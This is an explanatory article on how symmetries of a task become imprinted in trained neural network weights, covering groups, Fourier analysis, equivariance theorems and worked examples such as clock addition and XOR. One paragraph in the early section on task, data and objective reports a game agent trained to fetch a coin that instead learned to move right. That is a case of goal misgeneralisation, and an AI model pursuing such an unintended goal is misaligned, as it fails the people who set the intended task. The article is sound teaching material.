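# How symmetries of a task become imprinted in learned network weights

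## Basic ideas of symmetry, groups and network weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes on examples. Sometimes the rule behind the examples has a symmetry, meaning that a certain change to the inputs leaves the right answer unchanged or changes it in a predictable way. Networks that learn such rules often end up with weights in a matching pattern.

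Addition on a clock is the usual test case. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1, which you can work out by turning a hand. Ten hours is a turn of 300 degrees and three hours is a turn of 90, which makes 390 degrees, or one full circle plus 30 degrees, so the hand points to 1. A network is given only triples such as (10, 3, 1), in which "10" is an arbitrary label with no built-in relation to 9 or 11. Training attaches a vector, or list of numbers, to each label. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on such sums with 59 numbers on the dial, then plotted the vectors in the plane where they varied most. The vectors usually lay on a circle. A team at OpenAI had found such a circle in 2022 with 97 numbers on the dial, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024).

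Why does training on bare triples produce a circle? How much could someone work out from the finished weights alone about the rule the network learned, or about what the training optimised?

### Task, training data and objective

The task is the rule that links inputs to correct outputs. The training data are the examples the network gets. The objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers, such as a reward or a loss (a measure of error). In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a network whose task was to combine two elements of a group (defined below). Their data covered every possible pair of inputs, and their objective was the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network gives the right answer a higher probability. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used the same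 kind of task but trained their main network on only 40% of the pairs. They also used weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights during training.

These distinctions matter because a pattern in the weights can come from any of the three. Weight decay, for example, can determine which pattern has the lower total loss. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, compared two ways a network could arrange its output weights for K possible answers. The cross-entropy loss is slightly lower for an arrangement that spreads the answers as far apart as possible, which takes 96 dimensions for 97 answers. A circle needs only two dimensions and incurs a much smaller weight-decay penalty. Once the strength of the penalty passes a threshold, which shrinks roughly as 1/K, the circle has the lower total loss. The task and the examples are the same on both sides of that threshold, so addition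 alone does not explain the circle.

Training data can also lack a symmetry that the intended task has. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes an agent trained to fetch a coin in a video game. The coin was at the far right of every training level, and the agent learned to move right, which became clear when the coin was put somewhere else. The intended task has a mirror symmetry, since putting the coin on the left flips the correct direction, but the training levels had none. For agents, "objective" can also mean the goal that the agent's behaviour ends up pursuing, which here was to move right, whereas the training objective was to fetch the coin.

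### Invariance, equivariance and groups

Swapping the inputs 10 and 3 on the clock leaves the answer at 1. A function is *invariant* under a change of its input if the output stays the same. Moving the first input on by two hours, from 10 to 12, also moves the answer on by two hours, from 1 to 3. A function is *equivariant* if its output changes in a way that matches the change of the input. A task symmetry is a transformation of the inputs under which the task's function is invariant or equivariant.

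Mathematicians describe symmetries with groups because applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, and any symmetry can be undone. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation is associative, so (a∘b)∘c equals a∘(b∘c). The set contains an identity, which leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, and every element has an inverse that combines with it to give the identity.

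Clock addition forms a group. Its elements are the twelve hours, with 12 written as 0, and 0 is the identity. The inverse of 5 is 7, since 5 + 7 = 12, which is written as 0. The order of the two inputs does not matter, so the group is called commutative, or abelian.

A much smaller group describes swapping two inputs. It has two elements, "leave them" and "swap them", and the swap is its own inverse.

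The six ways of shuffling three objects form a group in which order matters. If the cards A, B, C are laid in a row, exchanging the first two and then the last two gives B, C, A. Exchanging the last two and then the first two gives C, A, B. The rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle form a group with the same structure, because each of them shuffles the three corners.

A group can describe the symmetries of a task, such as swapping the two inputs in addition, which leaves the sum unchanged. A group can also define the task itself, when a network has to learn to combine two elements a and b into a∘b. Such a task always has symmetries because the group operation is associative. Replacing the first input a with h∘a changes the correct answer from a∘b to (h∘a)∘b = h∘(a∘b), so the output changes by the same h.

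Some groups contain smaller groups, called subgroups. On a dial numbered 0 to 5, 0 and 3 form a subgroup, since 3 + 3 = 0. Combining every element of a subgroup with one fixed element gives a coset. Adding 0, 1 or 2 to each element of {0, 3} gives the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, the example in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). The numbers in each coset leave the same remainder when divided by 3.

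### Group elements as matrices

Networks work by multiplying and adding numbers, so it helps to turn group elements into numbers too. A *group representation* assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each element g in such a way that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices: ρ(g∘h) = ρ(g)ρ(h). (In machine learning "representation" more often means a network's internal activity, which is a different thing.) For the clock, the natural choice sends hour x to a rotation of the plane by 30x degrees:

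$$\rho(x)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos(30x^\circ) & -\sin(30x^\circ)\\ \sin(30x^\circ) & \cos(30x^\circ)\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying ρ(10) by ρ(3) gives a rotation by 390 degrees, which is the same matrix as ρ(1), so the matrix product corresponds to the sum 10 + 3 = 1.

If the hand moved 150 degrees per hour instead of 30, it would still return to its starting point after twelve hours, having gone round five times instead of once. The number of circuits is the *frequency*. The rotations at frequencies 1 to 5 are *irreducible representations*, or irreps. They cannot be split into smaller representations because no line through the centre of the plane stays in place under all the rotations. Frequencies 7 to 11 repeat them in mirror image. At frequencies 0 and 6, single numbers are enough, always 1 at frequency 0 and alternating between 1 and −1 at frequency 6. If the entries may be complex numbers,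 each irrep at frequencies 1 to 5 splits into two, and the clock then has twelve irreps of size one.

Single numbers cannot fully represent shuffles. Numbers multiply to the same result in either order, but the result of combining two shuffles, unlike that of adding two numbers, can depend on their order. The six shuffles of three objects have two irreps of size one. The first assigns 1 to every shuffle, and the second assigns 1 to shuffles made of an even number of swaps and −1 to those made of an odd number. The remaining irrep consists of the 2×2 matrices that rotate and reflect an equilateral triangle. The squares of the three sizes add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, the number of shuffles. For every finite group, the squared sizes of the irreps add up to the number of elements in the same way, provided the matrices can have complex entries.

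The *character* of a group representation is the trace of its matrix, the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For the clock at frequency 1 it equals 2cos(30x°), which is 2 at hour 0, about 1.73 at hour 1 and −2 at hour 6. Chughtai and colleagues use the general fact that, for real matrices, the character never exceeds the size of the matrix and equals it only when the matrix is the identity. The character can therefore test whether two elements are equal. One can check whether c is the right answer to a∘b by combining a∘b with the inverse of c and seeing whether the character of the result is at its maximum. The test is exact provided that different elements have different matrices.

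### The parts of a network

The small network that He and colleagues analysed consists of *neurons*, units that each add up some inputs and apply a fixed nonlinear function to the total. Each neuron has two tables of input weights, with one entry per group element, and a third table of output weights. Given inputs a and b, the neuron adds the entry for a in its first table to the entry for b in its second and squares the sum. For each possible answer c, it then multiplies this square by its output entry for c. The sum of these products over all neurons, with a scaling factor for each neuron, is the *logit* of c, the raw score that a fixed formula then turns into a probability.

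The input tables together form the *embedding*, the weights that turn symbols into vectors. The output tables form the *unembedding*, which turns internal vectors into scores for symbols. Other designs add another layer of weights between the embedding and the neurons. The main network of Chughtai and colleagues, trained on the 120 shuffles of five objects, turned each of its two inputs into a vector of 256 numbers and passed both vectors to 128 neurons.

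Networks trained on such tasks often show *grokking*, in which they fit their training examples early, but their accuracy on unseen examples stays poor for a long time and then rises suddenly. The OpenAI team found this by accident. According to Quanta Magazine, a team member forgot to stop a training run before going on holiday, and the network became accurate on sums it had never seen.

### The Fourier transform as a change of coordinates

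One of the input tables for the clock has twelve entries, one for each hour. It is therefore a function on the group, and a function on a group can be rewritten as a sum of parts, one for each irrep. This rewriting is the *Fourier transform on a group*. For the clock, a table ν becomes

$$\nu(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{11}\hat\nu(k)\,e^{2\pi i kx/12}$$

where the exponential is a compact way of writing a rotation at frequency k, and the coefficient $\hat\nu(k)$ records how much of that frequency the table contains. Twelve entries go in and twelve coefficients come out, so nothing is lost.

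The new coordinates can reveal a rule that is hard to see in the weights themselves. Suppose a neuron's table for hours 0 to 11 reads 1, −0.87, 0.5, 0, −0.5, 0.87, −1, 0.87, −0.5, 0, 0.5, −0.87. Its Fourier coefficients are zero except at frequencies 5 and 7, which always come as a pair when the weights are real numbers. So the list is a cosine wave that advances 150 degrees per hour. On the matching circle, the neighbours of hour 0 are hours 5 and 7, and hours 1 and 11 are almost on the opposite side. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (2024) used this transform to separate the circles in trained embeddings, and found that only a few were still sizeable at the end of training.

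Fourier coordinates suit the task because they simplify its symmetry. Shifting every hour by c moves all the entries of a table at once. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that in Fourier coordinates the same shift only multiplies each coefficient by its own fixed number, without mixing frequencies. A network can then build the whole addition table from a few shared waves instead of storing each sum separately.

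For a group that is not commutative the coefficients become matrices, one block for each irrep ρ of size $d_\rho$:

$$\hat\nu[\rho]=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\nu(g)\,\rho(g^{-1}),\qquad \nu(g)=\sum_{\rho} d_\rho\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\hat\nu[\rho]\,\rho(g)\big)$$

Here |G| is the number of elements in G. A table of six weights, one for each shuffle, becomes two single numbers and one 2×2 block, which is still six numbers.

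### Task symmetry and parameter symmetry

Swapping two neurons in the same layer of a network, each with all its incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. A change to the weights that leaves the network's function unchanged is called a *parameter symmetry*. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many kinds. Reordering neurons is a symmetry of any layer of interchangeable neurons, even one trained on pure noise labels, so it carries no information about the task. A layer of 128 neurons has about 4 × 10²¹⁵ equivalent orderings.

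Other parameter symmetries depend on the nonlinear function. In a network whose neurons square their input, reversing the sign of both input tables of a neuron doesn't change the network's output, so the difference between a weight of 0.4 in one training run and −0.4 at the same position in another may be meaningless. With the common ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged.

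An *imprint* is a regularity in trained weights that follows from a symmetry of the task or the data. To find one, we have to look at quantities that are unaffected by changes such as renumbering the coordinates or reordering the neurons. For example, the angle between the embedding vectors of two symbols stays the same when the coordinates are renumbered. We can also use counts over all neurons, which don't depend on the neurons' order. He and colleagues trained 1,024 neurons on a commutative group of 15 elements and counted how many had settled on each frequency.

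How well this comparison works depends on the networks' design. Zhao and colleagues report theorems showing that, under certain conditions, two networks that use the smooth function tanh and compute the same function have the same weights apart from renumbering of neurons and sign changes. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries, so two of them may behave identically even though no renumbering or rescaling turns one into the other.

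The two kinds of symmetry are not wholly independent. *Conservation Laws from Data Symmetry in Neural Networks* (2026) shows that a symmetry of the training data can give the training loss an extra parameter symmetry, even if nobody knows about the data symmetry. This is a parameter symmetry in a looser sense, because it preserves the loss but not necessarily the function the network computes.

Renumbering can also hide an imprint from anyone who inspects neurons one at a time. Suppose neuron 4 has input tables u and v, neuron 9 has the same tables in reverse order, and their outgoing weights are equal. Neither neuron is symmetric in the two inputs, but swapping the inputs only exchanges the two neurons' activations, so their combined contribution to every logit stays the same.

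## When a symmetric task gives symmetric weights

A network that has learned a symmetric task doesn't necessarily have symmetric weights. If a single unit that compares a weighted sum with a threshold can solve the task, it can also do so with symmetric weights, which one can find by averaging any working weights over the task's symmetries. In a network with hidden neurons, averaging can produce weights that no longer solve the task, and any symmetry may lie only in how the neurons relate to one another.

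### Averaging the weights of one unit

Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, defined a perceptron as a device that adds up weighted yes-or-no features of its input and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold. A feature might be "input 1 is on" or "inputs 1 and 2 are both on". The book's *group invariance theorem* applies when a finite group of rearrangements of the inputs never changes the correct answer and each rearrangement turns every available feature into an available feature. In that case, if any weights solve the task, some solution gives equal weights to all features that the rearrangements turn into one another.

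The same two researchers had already published a proof in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967). Call the features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, their weights α₁, α₂ and so on, and the threshold θ. Take an input x whose answer is yes. For every g in G, the rearranged input gx also has the answer yes, so its weighted sum exceeds θ as well. An average of numbers above θ is itself above θ:

$$\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\sum_i \alpha_i\,\varphi_i(gx) > \theta$$

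But φᵢ(gx) is the value of some other feature at x. The left side is therefore a weighted sum of the original features at x, and each feature's new weight is the average of the old weights over all the features that G connects to it. The same steps with "at most θ" cover the inputs whose answer is no.

In the OR task, the answer is yes if at least one of two inputs is 1. The weights (1, 3) with threshold 0.5 solve it, since the inputs (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) give totals of 0, 1, 3 and 4. Swapping the inputs doesn't change the answer, so (3, 1) works too. Their average, (2, 2), gives totals of 0, 2, 2 and 4, which are also on the correct sides of the threshold.

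The theorem guarantees only that symmetric weights exist. The weights (1, 3) also give the correct output for every input, so unequal weights are not evidence that the task is asymmetric.

Minsky and Papert mostly used the theorem to prove that certain perceptrons cannot exist. Suppose a unit could tell from two separate inputs whether they are equal. Averaging would then make its two weights the same number γ, and the total would be 0, γ or 2γ depending on how many inputs are on. It is impossible for 0 and 2γ to both exceed the threshold while γ, halfway between them, does not. More generally, suppose the rearrangements can carry any input to any other, as shifts do for the pixels of a picture whose edges wrap around. All single-pixel weights can then be equal, so a unit that uses only single pixels can only compare the number of black pixels with a threshold. Bruce and Easdown (1992), in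 *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, later used the theorem to repair another of the book's impossibility proofs.

In 1947, before the perceptron was invented, Pitts and McCulloch proposed that a nervous system might recognise a chord in any key, or a shape in any position, by averaging its responses to all the transformed versions. *Neural Logic, Invariance, and the Retina* (2026), a study of their work, points out that this averaging can discard information the task needs.

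### Why averaging fails with a hidden layer

XOR, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, is also unchanged when the inputs are swapped. No single unit can compute it, for the same reason as with equality, but two hidden ReLU neurons can:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$$

The input weights are (1, −1) for one neuron and (−1, 1) for the other. Neither neuron is symmetric, but swapping the inputs exchanges their outputs, so the sum stays the same. If we average each neuron's weights with their swapped version, as we did for OR, both neurons get the weights (0, 0) and the output is 0 for every input.

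The argument worked for OR because a weighted sum is linear in the weights, so averaging the weights also averages the totals. ReLU is not linear, so averaging the weights of a ReLU network does not generally average its outputs. We can still average the outputs directly, because ½f(x₁, x₂) + ½f(x₂, x₁) is symmetric for any f, and a network with twice as many neurons can compute it by including a mirrored copy of each neuron. A wide enough network therefore always has a solution in which the *set* of neurons is symmetric, even if no single neuron is.

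The same task symmetry is compatible with other arrangements. All three networks below give the right answer for the four possible inputs.

| Network | Effect of swapping the inputs |
|---|---|
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | exchanges the two neurons |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | leaves each neuron's activation unchanged |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(3x₂ − 3x₁ − 2) | neither |

The last network solves a symmetric task perfectly, but its weights have no imprint of the symmetry. Its output is symmetric only on the task's four inputs. For example, the output is 0.5 at (0.5, 0) but 0 at (0, 0.5).

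### When every layer must be equivariant

If a network's output is symmetric for all real-valued inputs, its weights are much more constrained. Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* that, under certain conditions, such a network is equivariant layer by layer, meaning that transforming the input transforms each hidden layer in a matching way, for instance by swapping neurons' activations.

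The main condition is that the weights are *identifiable*. This means that if other weights compute the same function, exactly one parameter symmetry of the hidden layers, such as a reordering of neurons, turns the original weights into them.

The proof is easiest to follow for one hidden layer of tanh neurons and an output that stays the same when two inputs are swapped. Because of this symmetry, swapping the two input weights of every neuron doesn't change the function the network computes. Identifiability then implies that the new neurons are the old ones in a different order, perhaps with some signs reversed. So each neuron is either symmetric itself or has a mirrored partner. For a deeper network and a general group element g, one transforms only the first and last layers, and identifiability gives a matching rearrangement of every hidden layer. Since each rearrangement is unique, the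 rearrangements for g and h combine into the one for g∘h, so the whole group acts on each layer.

Inactive neurons are an obvious exception. Shahverdi and colleagues give the example of two hidden neurons with input weights (1, 1) and (2, 3), where the second has an outgoing weight of zero. The output depends only on x₁ + x₂, so it is symmetric even though the weights (2, 3) are not. Setting those two weights to zero makes the layer symmetric without changing the function.

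Identifiability itself is a bigger obstacle. Apart from such degenerate cases, mathematicians have proved it for tanh, for a family of sigmoid-like functions and for sufficiently high powers. For deep ReLU networks it is an open problem. One difficulty is that ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, so a pair of ReLU neurons can pass a signal on unchanged. The theorem also doesn't cover skip connections, which carry signals past a layer and are common in modern networks. Nor does it determine *which* rearrangement of the neurons will occur. For example, both of the symmetric XOR networks above are equivariant layer by layer, but in different ways.

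Shahverdi and colleagues illustrated the theorem with four-layer networks trained either to classify or to reproduce small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The training data included left-right mirrored pictures, and during the second half of training the loss also penalised any failure of mirror symmetry in the output. With tanh in the first layer, most of the 64 filters (the input weights of the 64 neurons, drawn as pictures) were either mirror-symmetric or accompanied by a mirrored copy, sometimes with the signs reversed. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, many filters instead had a negated copy that was not mirrored, especially in the network that reproduced its input, as one would expect if pairs of neurons were bypassing the nonlinearity. In a network with eight attention heads (units that weigh different parts of the picture), mirroring the picture made two of the heads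 swap attention patterns.

These experiments show what the weights look like once the function is nearly symmetric. The loss rewarded mirror symmetry directly, so they leave open whether ordinary training on photographs would produce a symmetric function.

### What gradient training preserves

Whether training makes the function symmetric in the first place depends on the loss. Suppose that the training data contain every transformed version of each example, and that transforming the inputs has the same effect on the network's output as rearranging its weights. The loss L is then the same for the weights W and the rearranged weights gW. Differentiating L(gW) = L(W) gives

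$$\nabla L(gW)=g\,\nabla L(W)$$

so the gradient is equivariant. If W is symmetric, meaning gW = W, the gradient has the same symmetry, and a step along it leads to symmetric weights again. Arjevani and Field (2019), in *On the Principle of Least Symmetry Breaking in Shallow ReLU Models*, conclude that under gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, a network never loses a symmetry it started with. A unit that learns OR from all four examples and starts at (0, 0) will therefore always have two equal weights. Random batches can break this, because a batch may contain (1,0) without (0,1).

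When a symmetric task has only one best solution, that solution must be symmetric, because the task's symmetries turn a best solution into a best solution. OR has only one best solution if the unit is trained using a standard cross-entropy loss with weight decay, which makes the loss strictly convex, or bowl-shaped. Gradient descent with small enough steps then converges to equal weights from any starting point. In *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, Chen and Zhu (2023) found something similar without weight decay for binary classification by linear networks with a symmetry built into every layer. Under gradient flow, the direction of the resulting classifier's weights converges to that of the unique invariant classifier with the widest margin between the two classes. Under an additional assumption about how the symmetry group acts on the inputs, building in the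 symmetry is equivalent to training on all the transformed copies of the data.

Networks with hidden neurons usually have many solutions, but a symmetric start can keep training from finding any of them. Suppose a ReLU network without biases is trained on all four XOR examples, and each hidden neuron starts with two equal input weights. The two weights stay equal throughout training, so the output depends only on x₁ + x₂. Without biases, doubling the input doubles the output, so the output for (1,1) is always twice the output for (1,0), whereas XOR requires 0 for (1,1) and 1 for (1,0). The network can learn XOR only if something makes the two weights unequal, as random starting weights do.

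If the starting weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, W and gW are equally likely starting points. Training that takes W to W′ also takes gW to gW′, so W′ and gW′ are equally likely too. The distribution of trained networks is therefore symmetric, although a typical trained network isn't.

It follows that averaging the *outputs* of an ensemble, a set of many independently trained networks, should give a symmetric function. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved this for infinitely many, infinitely wide networks trained on every transformed copy of the data. The average is equivariant at every step of training and for any input, including inputs unlike the training data. In their experiments, finite ensembles with only a few members also showed a fairly high degree of equivariance. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through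 data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of finite width, trained on random batches with randomly transformed examples. This proof requires an architecture compatible with the symmetry and a symmetric distribution of starting weights, though whether the second condition is necessary remains open.

The ensemble results are of limited help in reading a symmetry from a single network's weights, because they hold even if each network is asymmetric in its own way and the asymmetries cancel only in the average.

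### Schur's lemma and linear problems

In linear problems, symmetry can determine the exact form of the solution because of *Schur's lemma*: over the complex numbers, a linear map M that commutes with every matrix ρ(g) of an irrep is a multiple of the identity.

The proof uses the fact that, over the complex numbers, M has at least one eigenvalue λ, a number for which Mv = λv has a non-zero solution v. If v is a solution then so is ρ(g)v, because M and ρ(g) commute. The solutions therefore form a space that every ρ(g) maps to itself. An irrep has no smaller non-zero space with this property, so the solutions fill the whole space and M = λI. The result can fail over the real numbers, since a quarter turn of the real plane commutes with all rotations but isn't a multiple of the identity. A companion result is that a linear map between two different irreps must be zero if it is compatible with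 both.

Now consider a linear map whose input and output are both lists of numbers around a dial, and suppose that shifting the input shifts the output equally. For a dial with four positions, its matrix must have the form

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}m_0&m_1&m_2&m_3\\ m_3&m_0&m_1&m_2\\ m_2&m_3&m_0&m_1\\ m_1&m_2&m_3&m_0\end{pmatrix}$$

Each row is the previous one moved one place to the right, so four numbers determine all sixteen entries. Applying M to the wave (1, i, −1, −i), which makes one turn around the dial, gives the same wave multiplied by m₀ + i·m₁ − m₂ − i·m₃. Schur's lemma explains why M only rescales the wave, whatever the four numbers are. Over the complex numbers, each frequency is a separate irrep that occurs only once in the space of four-entry lists, so M multiplies each wave by a number and cannot mix frequencies.

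The same reasoning applies to fitting a linear rule by least squares when the statistics of the data do not change under shifts. The matrix that governs the gradient commutes with shifts, so in Fourier coordinates the problem splits into a separate problem for each frequency. With step size η, gradient descent multiplies the remaining error at frequency k by 1 − ηλₖ at each step, where λₖ is the matrix's eigenvalue for the wave of that frequency. These eigenvalues, and therefore how fast training fits each wave, depend on the data, while the waves themselves follow from the symmetry.

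This does not yet explain the circles in networks that learn clock addition. Those networks are nonlinear and typically end up with a few frequencies, and which ones they end up with depends on the course of training. For some nonlinear networks, however, the weights must be Fourier weights if the output is invariant. This follows from an earlier theorem, whose method Shahverdi and colleagues generalised.

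### Partly symmetric solutions

Many cases lie between full symmetry and none. Arjevani and Field examined them in a *student-teacher* problem, in which one network learns to reproduce the output of another. The teacher takes d random inputs from a bell curve and outputs ReLU(x₁) + … + ReLU(x_d), so its weight matrix is the identity. The student also adds up the outputs of ReLU neurons, but it has to learn its weight matrix W. When the student has d neurons, reordering the rows of W doesn't change the loss, because it only renumbers the neurons. Reordering the columns, which correspond to the inputs, doesn't change the loss either. The identity matrix stays the same only when its rows and columns are reordered in the same way, which can be done in 720 ways for d = 6.

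Training sometimes gets stuck at weights that are worse than the teacher's but that no small change improves. Safran and Shamir had found such a local minimum for d = 6, and Arjevani and Field noticed its pattern:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}\alpha&\beta&\beta&\beta&\beta&\gamma\\ \beta&\alpha&\beta&\beta&\beta&\gamma\\ \beta&\beta&\alpha&\beta&\beta&\gamma\\ \beta&\beta&\beta&\alpha&\beta&\gamma\\ \beta&\beta&\beta&\beta&\alpha&\gamma\\ \delta&\delta&\delta&\delta&\delta&\epsilon\end{pmatrix}$$

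The 36 entries have only five different values. Five neurons play the same role and one is different, so the weights keep 120 of the 720 symmetries. No group of symmetries lies strictly between these 120 and the full 720, so Arjevani and Field call this the "least symmetry breaking".

They then trained 20-input students from 100 random starts. Every point where training settled had a block pattern of this type. When ten of the teacher's neurons had a weight of 1 and the other ten a weight of 2, the student's patterns became less symmetric to match. So a student that fails to find the teacher's weights can still have weights that reflect the teacher's symmetry.

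Arjevani and Field could not prove why the minima are so symmetric. *Symmetry & Critical Points* (2024) notes that the minima of a symmetric but non-convex function may have no symmetry at all. The paper develops methods for proving that particular problems have highly symmetric critical points (points where the gradient is zero). *Ubiquitous Symmetry at Critical Points Across Diverse Optimization Landscapes* (2025) reports experiments on four problems outside neural networks, including a model of attracting particles. In these experiments, two standard optimisation methods always ended at minima that retained some symmetry.

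One of Arjevani and Field's experiments shows how easily the pattern can disappear. They replaced the bell curve with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, which gave the same kind of patterns, and then gradually moved this range up to between 0 and 2. The trained weights lost their symmetry, even though reordering the inputs in any way still left the loss unchanged. This is probably because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. When all inputs are between 0 and 2, the teacher adds them up, and any student matrix without negative entries does the same if each of its columns sums to 1. Most of these matrices have no symmetry, and they all have the same loss as the symmetric ones.

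The pattern was also less clear in networks with four to six layers, where it appeared only in the layers closest to the input. But even when the weights don't show a symmetry, the shape of the loss around them may. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, Arjevani (2026) trained a three-layer student on the same teacher and examined the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. No reordering or rescaling of the neurons left the weights unchanged, but the Hessian had many symmetries, which forced groups of its eigenvalues to be exactly equal. Arjevani attributes these symmetries to the distribution of the data combined with how the network's output responds to small changes in its weights.

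### Structure that does not come from the task

Regular weights can also arise from parameter symmetries, which exist whatever the task is. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) considers any loss that stays the same when the weights are reflected in a mirror, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional surface through the origin. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, is one such reflection, and its mirror is the set of all networks in which the two neurons are identical.

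Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which pulls the weights of interchangeable neurons towards each other. Averaging weights of 1 and 3, so that both become 2, reduces this sum from 10 to 8, and averaging the weights of any two different neurons reduces it too. Averaging may increase the error on the data, but Ziyin proves that with strong enough weight decay the averaged network has the lower total loss. Noise from random batches can have a similar effect at high learning rates, even without weight decay. Once two neurons are identical, they receive identical gradients, so further training can't separate them.

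Other parameter symmetries lead to other regularities. If multiplying one set of weights by a number and dividing another set by it doesn't change the loss, weight decay tends to set both to zero. If any rotation of a weight matrix leaves the loss unchanged, the matrix's rank tends to fall, so it has fewer independent rows or columns.

Ziyin tested the prediction about identical neurons on ResNet18, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. With weight decay, the neurons in the second-to-last layer formed blocks whose members were active on the same pictures, but such blocks were rare without it. Blocks of identical neurons can form even when the task has no interchangeable inputs or classes, so finding blocks of equal weights in a network is not enough to show that the task has such a symmetry.

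Ziyin's theorem also applies to reflections that come from the task. In OR, exchanging the two input weights is such a reflection, and weight decay moves (1, 3) towards (2, 2). In XOR, the matching reflection exchanges the two input weights within every neuron, but averaging the first XOR network with its reflection gives both neurons the input weights (0, 0). Strong weight decay would produce perfectly symmetric weights that no longer solve the task.

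Removing one symmetry while keeping the rest of the training the same can show where a regularity comes from. Ziyin did this with matrix factorisation, where training approximates a given matrix by a product of two others. With noisy gradients, the 200-dimensional solutions had low rank. Adding a residual connection, a fixed term that removes the rotation symmetry of the weights, kept them at full rank, so the low rank had come from the parameter symmetry. To test for an imprint of the task symmetry, one can similarly keep the architecture and train it on data without that symmetry.

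## Swapped inputs and interchangeable symbols or labels

The simplest task symmetries are permutations, which swap two inputs, rename symbols or relabel the possible answers. Their imprints appear in some of the first networks trained by back-propagation, the standard method for computing how each weight affects the error.

### A detector of mirror symmetry

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, trained a network to recognise whether a row of six on/off inputs reads the same from both ends. The six inputs feed two hidden neurons, which feed one output neuron. Each neuron also adds a constant, called a bias, and squashes its total to a number between 0 and 1. The weights started at small random values, without which the two hidden neurons could never have become different. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible inputs, the input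 weights were:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 14.2 | −3.6 | 7.2 | −7.2 | 3.6 | −14.2 |
| Neuron B | −14.2 | 3.6 | −7.1 | 7.1 | −3.6 | 14.2 |

Both hidden neurons have a negative bias, so they stay mostly off unless the inputs activate them. Each has a weight of −8.8 to the output neuron, which has a bias of 6.4. The output is therefore on, meaning "symmetric", unless a hidden neuron turns it off.

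For the symmetric row 1 1 0 0 1 1, neuron A receives 14.2 − 3.6 + 3.6 − 14.2 = 0, and so does neuron B, so the output stays on. If the fifth input changes to 0, neuron A receives −3.6 and neuron B receives 3.6. Neuron B turns on, its −8.8 outweighs the bias of 6.4, and the output turns off.

The opposite signs make the total zero for every symmetric row, and the magnitudes must differ between pairs so that no other row totals zero. If the weights were 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, the asymmetric row 1 1 0 0 0 0 would also total 0, because the mismatch in the outer pair would cancel the mismatch in the next pair. The learned magnitudes are close to the ratio 1:2:4, and no combination of 1, 2 and 4 with plus or minus signs adds up to zero.

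Other ratios work too, such as 2:3:4. But if every mismatch must produce a total of at least 1, then 1, 2 and 4 are the magnitudes with the smallest sum of squares, which may be why training that starts from small weights tends to find them. Cybertronai's *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, a hobbyist project, re-ran the experiment with inputs coded as −1 and 1. Of 30 random starts, 20 solved the task, and 17 of those 20 ended near 1:2:4. The largest weights could fall on any of the three pairs.

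These weights carry only part of the task's symmetry. We can exchange the two inputs within any mirrored pair, and reorder the three pairs, without changing any correct answer. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 6 = 48 rearrangements, counting the one that moves nothing. Only two of them, reversing the whole row and leaving it alone, map the pair of hidden neurons to itself. Reversing the row exchanges neurons A and B, just as swapping the inputs exchanged the neurons in the first XOR network. Exchanging only inputs 1 and 6 would turn neuron A into one with weights −14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, 14.2, and the network has no such neuron.

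A solution that treated all three pairs alike would need more than two neurons. Six would be enough, with two for each pair. For inputs 1 and 6, for example, one neuron would detect when input 1 exceeds input 6, and the other would detect the reverse. The width of the network therefore limits how much of a task's symmetry can show up in its weights.

### Two families with the same tree

The symmetry in the mirror detector moves positions, while the one in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) exchanges people. An English family and an Italian family, each with twelve members, have family trees of the same shape. The network receives a person and one of twelve relationships, such as "Colin" and "has aunt", and has to turn on the outputs for all the correct answers, here Margaret and Jennifer. Colin's Italian counterpart is Alfonso, whose aunts are Gina and Angela.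 A true statement stays true when everyone in it is replaced by their counterpart.

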